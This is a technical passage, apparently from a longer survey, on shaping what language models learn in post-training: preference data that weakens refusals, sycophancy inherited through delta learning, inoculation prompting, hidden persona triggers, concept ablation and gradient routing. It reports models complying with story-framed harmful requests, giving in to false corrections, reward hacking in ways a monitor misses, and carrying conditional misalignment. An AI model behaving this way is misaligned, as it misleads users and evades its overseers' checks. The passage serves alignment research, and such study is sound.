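One prediction was that training on Dolci would weaken the model's refusals. The rankings pointed to many pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, often because the request is set in a story. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a less technical account of the same study, quotes a prompt that asks the model to play a rogue AI in "Cyberia", a fictional world without ethics, and find a dealer who sells a certain substance. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses.

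As predicted, the trained models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO than before it on standard safety tests. Bhalla and colleagues found the same in OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tulu 3, another of Ai2's preference datasets. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so some of the change was a general decline in refusing, which developers would partly welcome.

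Goodfire reports that correcting the training data corrected the model's behavior. Its example is a request to describe, supposedly for a thriller, a character who has illegally made a Glock pistol fully automatic. The model refused before DPO, tried to help after ordinary DPO, and refused again after training on the corrected dataset. Across the four models, however, filtering gave less consistent results than lowering the reward for unwanted concepts. Lowering the reward was the only method that fairly reliably increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Removing pairs can stop a model from learning to comply, but it adds no new training signal for refusing.

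In its own September account of the study, Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the decline in refusals to these Dolci pairs. It says the researchers could trace the problem this far because they had every chosen and rejected response, the checkpoints from between training stages, and a training recipe they could rerun. They could therefore change one part of the recipe and compare the result with the official model. For most commercial models, only the developer has all of this.

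### Faults that remained after filtering

The prompt-first search also found faults too narrow for most evaluations to detect. After DPO, the model praised users who offered pseudo-profound theories of physics. When asked for resources on sensitive topics, it supplied more links, almost all invented. It became better at naming the benchmark a question came from. It also wrote enthusiastically in a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish.

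Bhalla and colleagues tried several interventions on these four behaviours. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable, and even these links remained more common than before DPO. For the fan fiction, they used text search to remove the matching pairs from the DPO data, but DPO still somewhat increased the behaviour. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data. DPO had probably amplified something the model had learned during SFT, so cleaning the DPO data alone was not enough.

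Filtering can also affect more than its target. DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress these one at a time by leaving the relevant tokens out of training. This was among the most effective methods and generally preserved the model's other abilities. But when a linear probe selected the tokens, the other kinds of formatting also declined, apparently because the probe had learned to detect formatting in general. Selecting tokens with SAE features was more selective but had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that an SAE may have separate features for bold text in different contexts, so a filter that uses only some of them would miss some of the bold text. Token filtering also worked less well than other interventions against deliberately planted traits that run through a whole response, such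 as a cheerful tone.

### A fault with no examples to remove

Filtering helps less when no particular examples cause the fault. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after DPO on Dolci.

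Almost nothing in Dolci resembles this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and none of the chosen responses in those pairs wrongly gives in. When exactly one of the two responses accepted a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the labels appear to discourage sycophancy. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the same data. It identified under 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected responses than chosen ones.

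Blank and colleagues applied the probe method that had worked on OLMo 2, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. Fel and colleagues built a different probe and got a small, statistically significant reduction by removing 30,000 pairs, but the tokens that activated their probe most strongly looked much like those that activated a random direction. Bhalla and colleagues had also searched Dolci for sycophancy and found little outside the physics cluster.

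The proposed cause is how Ai2 produced nearly half of the pairs. For 125,000 prompts, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. This technique is called delta learning because the student is supposed to learn from the difference in quality between its two teachers. But the teachers also differ in how often they give in when challenged. When Blank and colleagues challenged their answers, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%.

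The mathematics of DPO suggests how this difference could reach the student. DPO implicitly assigns each response y a reward of β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the model being trained, π_ref is the fixed copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. If one teacher, C, writes every chosen response and another, R, writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

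which is high for anything that C is more likely to write than R. Qwen3-32B gives in about 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so giving in would earn a reward of roughly ln 22.5 ≈ 3.1, although no pair shows it happening. The formula does not explain how the student picks up this tendency from texts about other things, and nobody has yet traced that mechanism.

The experiments fit the explanation well. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. With Qwen3-32B as the chosen teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one, the student gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that DPO did, while six other methods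 that train on a contrast between good and bad responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Reversing the labels is not a remedy, however, since it reduced the student's accuracy on the full set of questions from about 58% to 39%, partly by making many of its answers unreadable.

A toy calculation shows why a signal of this kind survives filtering. Suppose each pair pushes the model towards sycophancy by 0.01 on average, with random variation of about 1 in either direction. Nobody could detect the push in a single pair. Over 10,000 pairs the pushes add up to 100, equal to the typical random total of √10,000 = 100. Over 100,000 pairs they add up to 1,000, against a random total of about 316. Training is not a simple sum, but the measured rates also rose with the amount of data. The student gave in 14% of the time with 10,000 randomly selected delta-learning pairs, 27% with 50,000,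 and 33% with 100,000. About 75,000 pairs were enough for the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of Dolci and get an equally sycophantic model.

The size of the effect depends on how the user objects. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that proposed a specific wrong answer. OLMo 3 already gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO, which left almost no room for an increase. Qwen3-0.6B gave in slightly more often than Qwen3-32B, so the strong teacher is more sycophantic only in some situations. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

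If the explanation is right, developers should change where the responses come from instead of searching for bad ones. Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy. A judge can select both from the outputs of a large pool of models. Ai2 had produced another 125,000 Dolci pairs in roughly this way, and a student trained only on those gave in 21% of the time. The official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data also came from a pool, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When the researchers had the two Qwen models rewrite the responses in that data, the rate after DPO was 27% instead of 7%. Fel and colleagues left the data unchanged and prevented the increase by penalizing the model's reliance on sycophancy.

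SFT data can also carry hidden traits. According to *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a post on the Alignment Forum, behaviours are hard to filter out of SFT data and can still pass from the teacher model that wrote the responses to the student model. The researchers do not know which examples are responsible. Some may contain versions of the trait too mild for a filter to catch. The cause may also be subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between models through data that show no sign of it.

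### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with a model already in use. Its update to GPT-4o agreed with users too readily, even when they were plainly wrong, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

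The update had done well in offline evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Inspecting individual ratings would probably not have helped, because a thumbs-up from someone who enjoyed an agreeable answer accurately records what that person liked. The problem was how much such ratings counted in the reward.

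## Supplying an unwanted trait during training so that the weights need not learn it

Developers can also leave the training responses unchanged and supply the unwanted trait from outside the weights during training. Suppose a model is trained on correct answers that all happen to be in Spanish. A developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. The model can then produce Spanish without any change to its weights, so it mostly learns to answer correctly. After training, the developer removes the instruction and the model goes back to English.

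This could work because the gradient is smaller when the model already gives the training response a high probability. Suppose the first word of a response is Spanish, and the model gives it a probability of 1% by default but 90% with the instruction. The instruction lowers the loss, −ln p, from 4.6 to 0.1. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that word has size 1 − p, so the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

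### Explaining a concept away

Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a concept, and they derive it from the objective behind RL and preference training. Both look for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the price of moving. For a single prompt x, with r(x, y) as the reward for response y, the objective is

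Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best model is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

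Now suppose the reward is the sum of a wanted part r_w and an unwanted part r_u. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

π* ∝ π₀ × exp(r_w/β) × exp(r_u/β)

If an intervention temporarily multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(r_u/β) and the model trains towards the same responses as before, the weights only have to learn the remaining factor, exp(r_w/β). When the intervention ends, the model keeps only that learned factor.

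For example, suppose β = 1, a correct answer earns a reward of ln 4, and a flattering one earns ln 3. The starting model produces all four combinations of correct or incorrect and flattering or not equally often. Ordinary training multiplies the share of correct answers by 4 and of flattering ones by 3, then rescales. In the last two columns, an intervention triples the odds of flattery during training.

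| Response | Start | After ordinary training | Start, with flattery supplied | After training, flattery no longer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flattering | 25% | 60% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Correct, plain | 25% | 20% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Wrong, flattering | 25% | 15% | 37.5% | 10% |
| Wrong, plain | 25% | 5% | 12.5% | 10% |

To get from the third column of figures to the 60/20/15/5 split in the data, the weights multiply the shares of correct answers by 1.6 and those of wrong answers by 0.4, whether or not the answers flatter. With the intervention removed, the model is correct 80% of the time, as it is after ordinary training, but it flatters 50% of the time instead of 75%.

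The derivation assumes that the intervention has the right strength, that what the model learns carries over once the intervention ends, and that the two concepts are independent. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the first two assumptions into a formula for training with an added instruction:

T_after − T_before = k (T_data − T_prompted)

The effect of training with an instruction that brings out a trait can be modeled as T_after = T_before + k(T_data − T_prompted). T_before and T_after are the trait's levels under a normal prompt, T_data is its level in the training responses, T_prompted is the level the instruction brings out before training, and k is the share of the change that carries over to the normal prompt. If a model scores 20 out of 100 for brevity, the data score 80, the instruction brings out 70 and k is 1, brevity rises only to 30. If the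 instruction brings out 95 instead, brevity falls to 5. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini on eight traits, k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large changes.

In the same test, when the training responses were playful and brief, a model trained with an instruction to be brief learned nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the responses were empathetic and playful, though, asking for playfulness during training also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic anyway, so the instruction already accounted for both traits and the model did not need to learn either.

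### Steering towards the trait

Preventative steering supplies the trait through the activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. An automatic procedure starts from a written description of the trait, collects responses that show it and responses that suppress it, and takes the difference between the two sets' mean activations. It keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers add a multiple of this vector at that layer during fine-tuning, but not when the model is in use.

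Supplying the trait during training is the reverse of suppressing it at inference time. Suppose the training responses need an activation of 5 along the trait's direction and the model's own activation is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If steering supplies it instead, the weights can stay the same, and the activation returns to 1 when the steering stops. But training examples need different amounts, so with a fixed steering strength the weights may still learn to add a little activation or to counteract the steering.

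### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting supplies the unwanted trait through an instruction in the training prompts. Two groups tested the idea at the same time in 2025 and agreed on a name. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When every training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English but still often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise, it answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. They also tried a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the Spanish half included the instruction to speak Spanish, it answered in French.

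A more serious use is against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes in art, all of which cause emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented the broad misbehaviour in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction described general malice and not the coding errors.

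The meaning of the instruction matters. A prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention the errors in the code had no effect. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish outright. The equivalent prompt for writing in capitals, "You are Alice", was much weaker, and the researchers could not explain why.

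Wichers and colleagues tested four faults, one of them similar to the drain detector. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The test set reversed this pattern. Telling the model about the pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. In a coding experiment, every training solution just hard-coded the answer to the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model still wrote correct programs more often than the untrained one, presumably because it had learned Python syntax and how to follow a request.

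The method is sensitive to wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" prevented sycophancy about mathematics far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Training with instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing among candidate prompts by checking how strongly each one brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four of the five cases, this correlated with the prompt's later effectiveness at between 0.57 and 0.90. The method also needs a model that will comply with the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out harmful traits often fail, possibly because the model refuses. The strongest of ten rewordings in that paper included the phrase "villainous and wicked advisor".

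In the fifth case, no instruction made the Qwen 2 model hack before training, yet the instructions still reduced hacking after training. The explanation so far doesn't easily account for this, because an instruction that doesn't elicit hacking leaves the weights to learn all of it. The model may have learned to hack only when the instruction is present. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt. That effect can't explain the whole benefit, because instructions unrelated to the fault did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests.

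### Traits that return with the right cue

If a model has tied a trait to an instruction, something similar to the instruction may bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could make their models misbehave, although it describes the opposite of what the models had been trained on. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to follow requests for the bad behaviour.

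In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the answer format from the 90 examples. The researchers trained ten other models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of responses. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100% for the models in which inoculation had worked. The rate was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only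 prompts very close to that one brought it back.

The off-the-shelf dataset may be part of the problem. If another model wrote the responses, the instruction accounts for the trait but not the exact wording, and the weights have to learn the difference. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt and trained it on those answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer caused any misbehaviour. The exact inoculation prompt still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

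Another approach replaces ordinary words with a marker that users are unlikely to type. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes adding a new "quarantine" token to the training prompts. Prompts that mentioned quarantine still raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions similar to the training data, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions. Mentions of a sandbox or a simulation had smaller effects. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes mixing in clean examples to narrow the triggers and preserve traits that developers want.

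Hidden triggers can also arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code diluted with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Inoculation can therefore still be worthwhile, as long as developers test the model with cues from its training data as well as with standard questions.

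Inoculation prompting is the only method in this section that frontier developers are known to use. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking in the company's RL training, and Anthropic's risk reports describe using it for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It is easy to add to an existing training system because an instruction needs no access to the activations. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a 2026 result by Wong and colleagues that it protects only partially against reward hacking itself in RL.

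### Removing the concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, seems to do the opposite. During fine-tuning it deletes the unwanted direction from the activations, and afterwards it lets the direction back in. With v as a concept direction of length 1, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − v(vᵀh)

The effect can still be similar, because in both cases learning the trait does little to reduce the training loss. Steering and prompting already supply the trait, so the weights need not produce it. Ablation makes the trait useless by deleting whatever earlier layers write along v before later layers can read it, so the gradient that flows back through this step has no component along v. Training also puts no pressure on later layers to start using the direction, because it is always empty.

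Suppose engineers set the drain signal to zero while training the toy X-ray classifier, whose score is a × lung + b × drain. The weight b then receives no gradient and stays at zero, while a grows as usual. When they restore the drain signal, it has no effect on the score. An untreated patient with a collapsed lung correctly scores +a.

Supplying the drain would have failed here. If the engineers had temporarily added 5 × drain to the score, every collapsed lung in the archive would have scored +15 and every healthy one −15 before training began. The loss would have been almost zero, so the classifier would have learned almost nothing about lungs. Drains and collapsed lungs always occur together in the toy archive, so supplying one removes the need to learn the other, just as supplying playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. The restaurant reviews left more to learn, because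 ambiance alone isn't enough to distinguish a 3 from a 4.

A different drawback of ablation is that it also makes the concept unavailable for legitimate purposes. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to recognise harmfulness to refuse a harmful request. A model that cannot represent harm during training would struggle to learn when to refuse.

The network may also learn another way to represent what developers have deleted, as happened when Goodfire removed pirate speech from the gradient but left it in the text. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on CAFT, explains when to expect this in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent may find a way round any intervention, but it usually takes the path of least resistance. If getting round the intervention is the only way to do well on the task, the intervention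 has to be very robust. If a wanted solution is also available, getting round the intervention only has to be harder than learning that solution, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar".

Suppose the ablation in the toy classifier is leaky and cuts the drain signal from 3 to 0.3 instead of to zero. Then b grows to 0.3a. When the full signal returns, an untreated patient scores a − 3 × 0.3a = 0.1a, which is still positive and therefore correct. The leak does little harm because the lung signal reduces the loss faster. If the images contained no lung signal, b would keep growing until it compensated for the weaker drain signal. Pirate text resembles this second case, because a model can't predict it well without learning to talk like a pirate. Emergent misalignment is closer to the first, because a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general.

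Nanda says the CAFT experiments showed that this "seems to somewhat work". Nanda expects such interventions to be most useful for shaping how a model generalises, and doubts that frontier developers will soon rebuild their training systems to use model internals.

### Tests on planted traits and ordinary preference data

Most of these experiments used small datasets designed to teach a single fault. Bhalla and colleagues instead used a full post-training run to compare steering and inoculation prompting with token filtering and with lowering the reward for a concept. They first planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding a position on contested questions, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. To do this, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses (87,000) and replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs (13,680) with pairs in which only the chosen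 response showed the trait. The goblin data made the model mention goblins in about half of its answers on a suite of standard tests.

They then repeated DPO with each intervention. For inoculation, they added a description of the trait to the prompt for the chosen response only, such as a request to use "goblin" three to six times as a metaphor. For steering, they computed a difference of means from separate examples and added it during training. Both methods substantially reduced the planted traits, as did lowering the reward, but the size of the reduction depended on the trait. Conditions were favourable because the researchers knew exactly what they had planted, and the directions they used identified each trait almost perfectly (AUROCs of 0.97 or higher).

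Their test on the five formatting habits that the model picks up from Dolci was harder. They aimed each intervention at one habit but counted all five by text search, so the results did not depend on a judge's leniency. On their scale, 0% meant no improvement on ordinary DPO and 100% meant a return to the rate before DPO. Token filtering and lowering the reward were the most consistent at getting close to 100%, while steering and inoculation were less reliable. Every method, not only token filtering, also strongly affected the habits it was not aimed at. The derivation would predict this when its concepts are not independent, as is likely here, since someone who likes tables in an answer probably likes bold text as well.

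Inoculation prompting did so little to counter Dolci's weakening of refusals that Bhalla and colleagues left it out of their results. Steering also did poorly at first. They tried to strengthen refusals by steering while the model processed the chosen responses, but training weakened the refusal direction, so adding it to the finished model caused fewer refusals than it had before training. Recomputing the direction after training only partly solved this. They attribute the failure to the data, which were teaching the model to comply, and think the model learned to do so in a way that bypassed the steering.

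Bhalla and colleagues then steered towards refusal on the rejected responses, which included many of the refusals. This accounted for the refusals that DPO was teaching the model to avoid, instead of trying to counteract that training. It worked better and left the refusal direction more usable, but still did not match lowering the reward. They attribute this to steering's reliance on one chosen layer. With a changed reward, gradient descent can make the adjustment anywhere in the network, so it has fewer constraints to work around.

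## Controlling which parameters learn from which examples

Developers can also modify the update itself to control which weights an example can change. In the simplest approach, which Goodfire illustrates with arithmetic written in pirate speech, developers work out what the model would learn from the text, remove the pirate-speech part of the gradient, and apply the rest.

### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

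Goodfire splits the gradient by comparing it with the directions of SAE features. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, and at one token the loss would fall fastest if they moved in the direction (0.5, 1). The arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0) and activation 2, so it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. The pirate feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 3, so it scores 3 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = 3.3. The pirate feature's higher score means that the model would mostly learn pirate speech from this token.

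Subtracting 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) from the update (0.5, 1) removes its component along the pirate direction and leaves (−0.16, 0.12). But because the pirate and arithmetic directions overlap, this also lowers the arithmetic score from 1 to −0.32, so the edited update would make the arithmetic slightly worse.

A finer decomposition might reduce that kind of damage. The method in *Gradient Atoms* (2026) works on weight gradients instead of activations. It computes one gradient per training document, rescales the gradients so that equal steps change the loss about equally, and looks for sparse components, the best of which correspond to recognisable behaviours. The larger problem is that even with a perfect decomposition, training on the text still rewards pirate speech.

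Suppose a model needs a pirate score of 5 to predict the text well, and its score is p + 0.1q. Here p is the activation along the known pirate direction, and q is the activation along another direction that slightly affects word choice. Ordinary training raises p ten times as fast as q and stops at about p = 4.95 and q = 0.5. If developers delete the gradient for p, q grows until it reaches 50 and supplies the whole score. This takes about 100 times as many steps, but the model still learns to talk like a pirate. A real network has thousands of other directions that could contribute, so the extra training needed is probably much shorter.

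*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned the model on malicious answers, and another model then scored it for "evil" from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 90.0. Deleting the gradient's component along the evil direction gave 89.6, so it offered practically no protection. When they instead made that component always push against the trait, the score was 0.5. The direction therefore affects what the model learns, but deleting it from the gradient is not enough to prevent the trait. The fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data, and with longer training the model might still learn the trait despite the reversal. Goodfire likewise suggests that reversing the pirate component might turn pirate texts into training against pirate speech.

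### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets the model learn the trait but confines the learning to a part of the network that developers can remove afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ − η m(z) ⊙ ∇L(z)

where z is a training example, m(z) is a mask with one number per weight, and ⊙ multiplies each weight's gradient by its own mask value. For an example with the unwanted trait, the mask is 1 in the removable region and 0 everywhere else. For other examples it is 1 everywhere. When training ends, developers set the removable region to zero.

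Cloud and colleagues apply the mask a little earlier, while backpropagation is still computing the gradient. Backpropagation works out how the loss depends on each activation v from the activations u that v feeds into. They multiply each of these contributions by a factor α, which can differ from one example to the next:

∂̃L/∂v = Σ α (∂̃L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

The tilde marks the altered derivative, and setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. The forward pass does not change, so the method does not limit how far the model can reduce its loss on pirate text. This is why the method fits Goodfire's rule about not working against gradient descent.

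To see what happens when some labels are missing, suppose the pirate score is r + f, where f comes from the removable region and r from the rest of the network. The text again requires a score of 5. If every pirate text has a label, only f learns, so it reaches 5, and removing it brings the score back to 0.

Now suppose half the pirate texts have no label. Each labelled text raises only f, while each unlabelled one raises r and f equally, so f grows twice as fast as r. Training stops at f = 3.33 and r = 1.67, and the model keeps a third of the trait after removal. A data filter would have removed only the labelled half, and training on the rest would have raised r to 5. If the labelled texts came first, f would already be 5 when the unlabelled ones arrived, so they would not raise r.

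Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Labelled examples build features in the removable region. Those features also help predict similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error and leaves less for the other weights to learn. This only works if the region is active on the unlabelled examples. DEMix, an older method, fails here because it gives each kind of data its own module and runs only one module at a time, so the ordinary module has to learn the unlabelled examples by itself.

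### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues first trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from it. They routed digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other. A second decoder that received only the 5–9 half could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, a single token, "California", was routed to one dimension of the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which had not been routed. This is encouraging for anyone who can label only the most obvious cases of a fault.

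The main comparison of routing with data filtering used a 28-million-parameter model and children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. The researchers added neurons for the forest stories, trained the model with routing, deleted those neurons, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some of the forest stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data routed.

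In a larger test, on virology in a 700-million-parameter model, the deletion was less selective at first. Deleting the region raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on virology text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two virology examples. After that, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on virology. The removal ended up selective, but the rest of the network had depended heavily on the deleted neurons.

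### Removing knowledge from larger language models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) dealt with this dependence during training. They masked the gradients of the weights directly and switched off the removable region on some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

| Training text | Removable region | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
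| Labelled as unwanted | On | Removable region only |
| Unlabelled | On | All |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Off | All the others |

In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its ability in Spanish. The removable part of each layer was only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons. The researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the remaining weights. If they had instead filtered the labelled Spanish out of the training data, all of the unlabelled material would have leaked. Leakage fell steadily as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters.

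They also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from a real topic classifier. A weak filter discarded only biology articles, and a strict one also discarded medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the loss in ability as a share of training computation. A loss of 5% means the model does as well as an ordinary one trained with 5% less computation.

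| Method | Cost: general knowledge | Cost: neighbouring fields | Cost: biology | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5% | 38% | 99% | 350 |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | about 95% | 325 |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | about 95% | 350 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the freed computation went to training on other articles. Routing removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring fields than the strict filter did. When a conventional unlearning method was applied after training, the biology came back after only 50 steps. Routing may resist relearning partly because it produces a somewhat weaker model. Shilov and colleagues compared the routed model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general ability. The routed model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one.

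In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each a small module that a developer could switch off. They scored a model on each subject by the fraction of ordinary training that would have given the same loss, so a removed subject should score low. At every size, routing came close to matching separate models trained on filtered data, although the results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from one run each.

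Missing labels again gave routing an advantage over filtering. When half the training data had no labels, a 400-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with routing and 0.85 with filtering, though its general ability was slightly lower with routing (0.96 against 0.99). When the labels were complete, a simpler method did about as well as routing. It trains the model on filtered data, freezes it, and then teaches each sensitive subject to a separate adapter. Routing therefore seems most useful when developers know that their labels are incomplete.

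Roland and colleagues could also adjust how strictly they separated the subjects. In a test on children's stories, they varied how often a labelled story could update the shared weights as well as its own module. Changing this from never to always raised general ability from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

### Routing reward hacking into a removable adapter

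Reward hacking is closer to the faults in the earlier sections than knowledge of virology is, since someone may want to keep that knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking during post-training, using a monitor that detects only some of the hacks.

The usual response is to lower the reward whenever the monitor flags an answer, but the model can then learn the bad behaviour that the monitor misses. In one toy task, a small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and the faulty reward is higher for answers containing "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor doesn't flag "indeed". Penalising flagged answers teaches the model to say "indeed" every time.

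Ward and colleagues do not change the reward. They freeze the original model and add two adapters, one to keep and one to remove. Flagged answers update only the removable adapter, and all other answers update both. They double the updates from flagged answers because freezing one adapter would otherwise halve the total update towards those answers, in effect lowering their reward. They also train the model on separate tasks with the removable adapter switched off.

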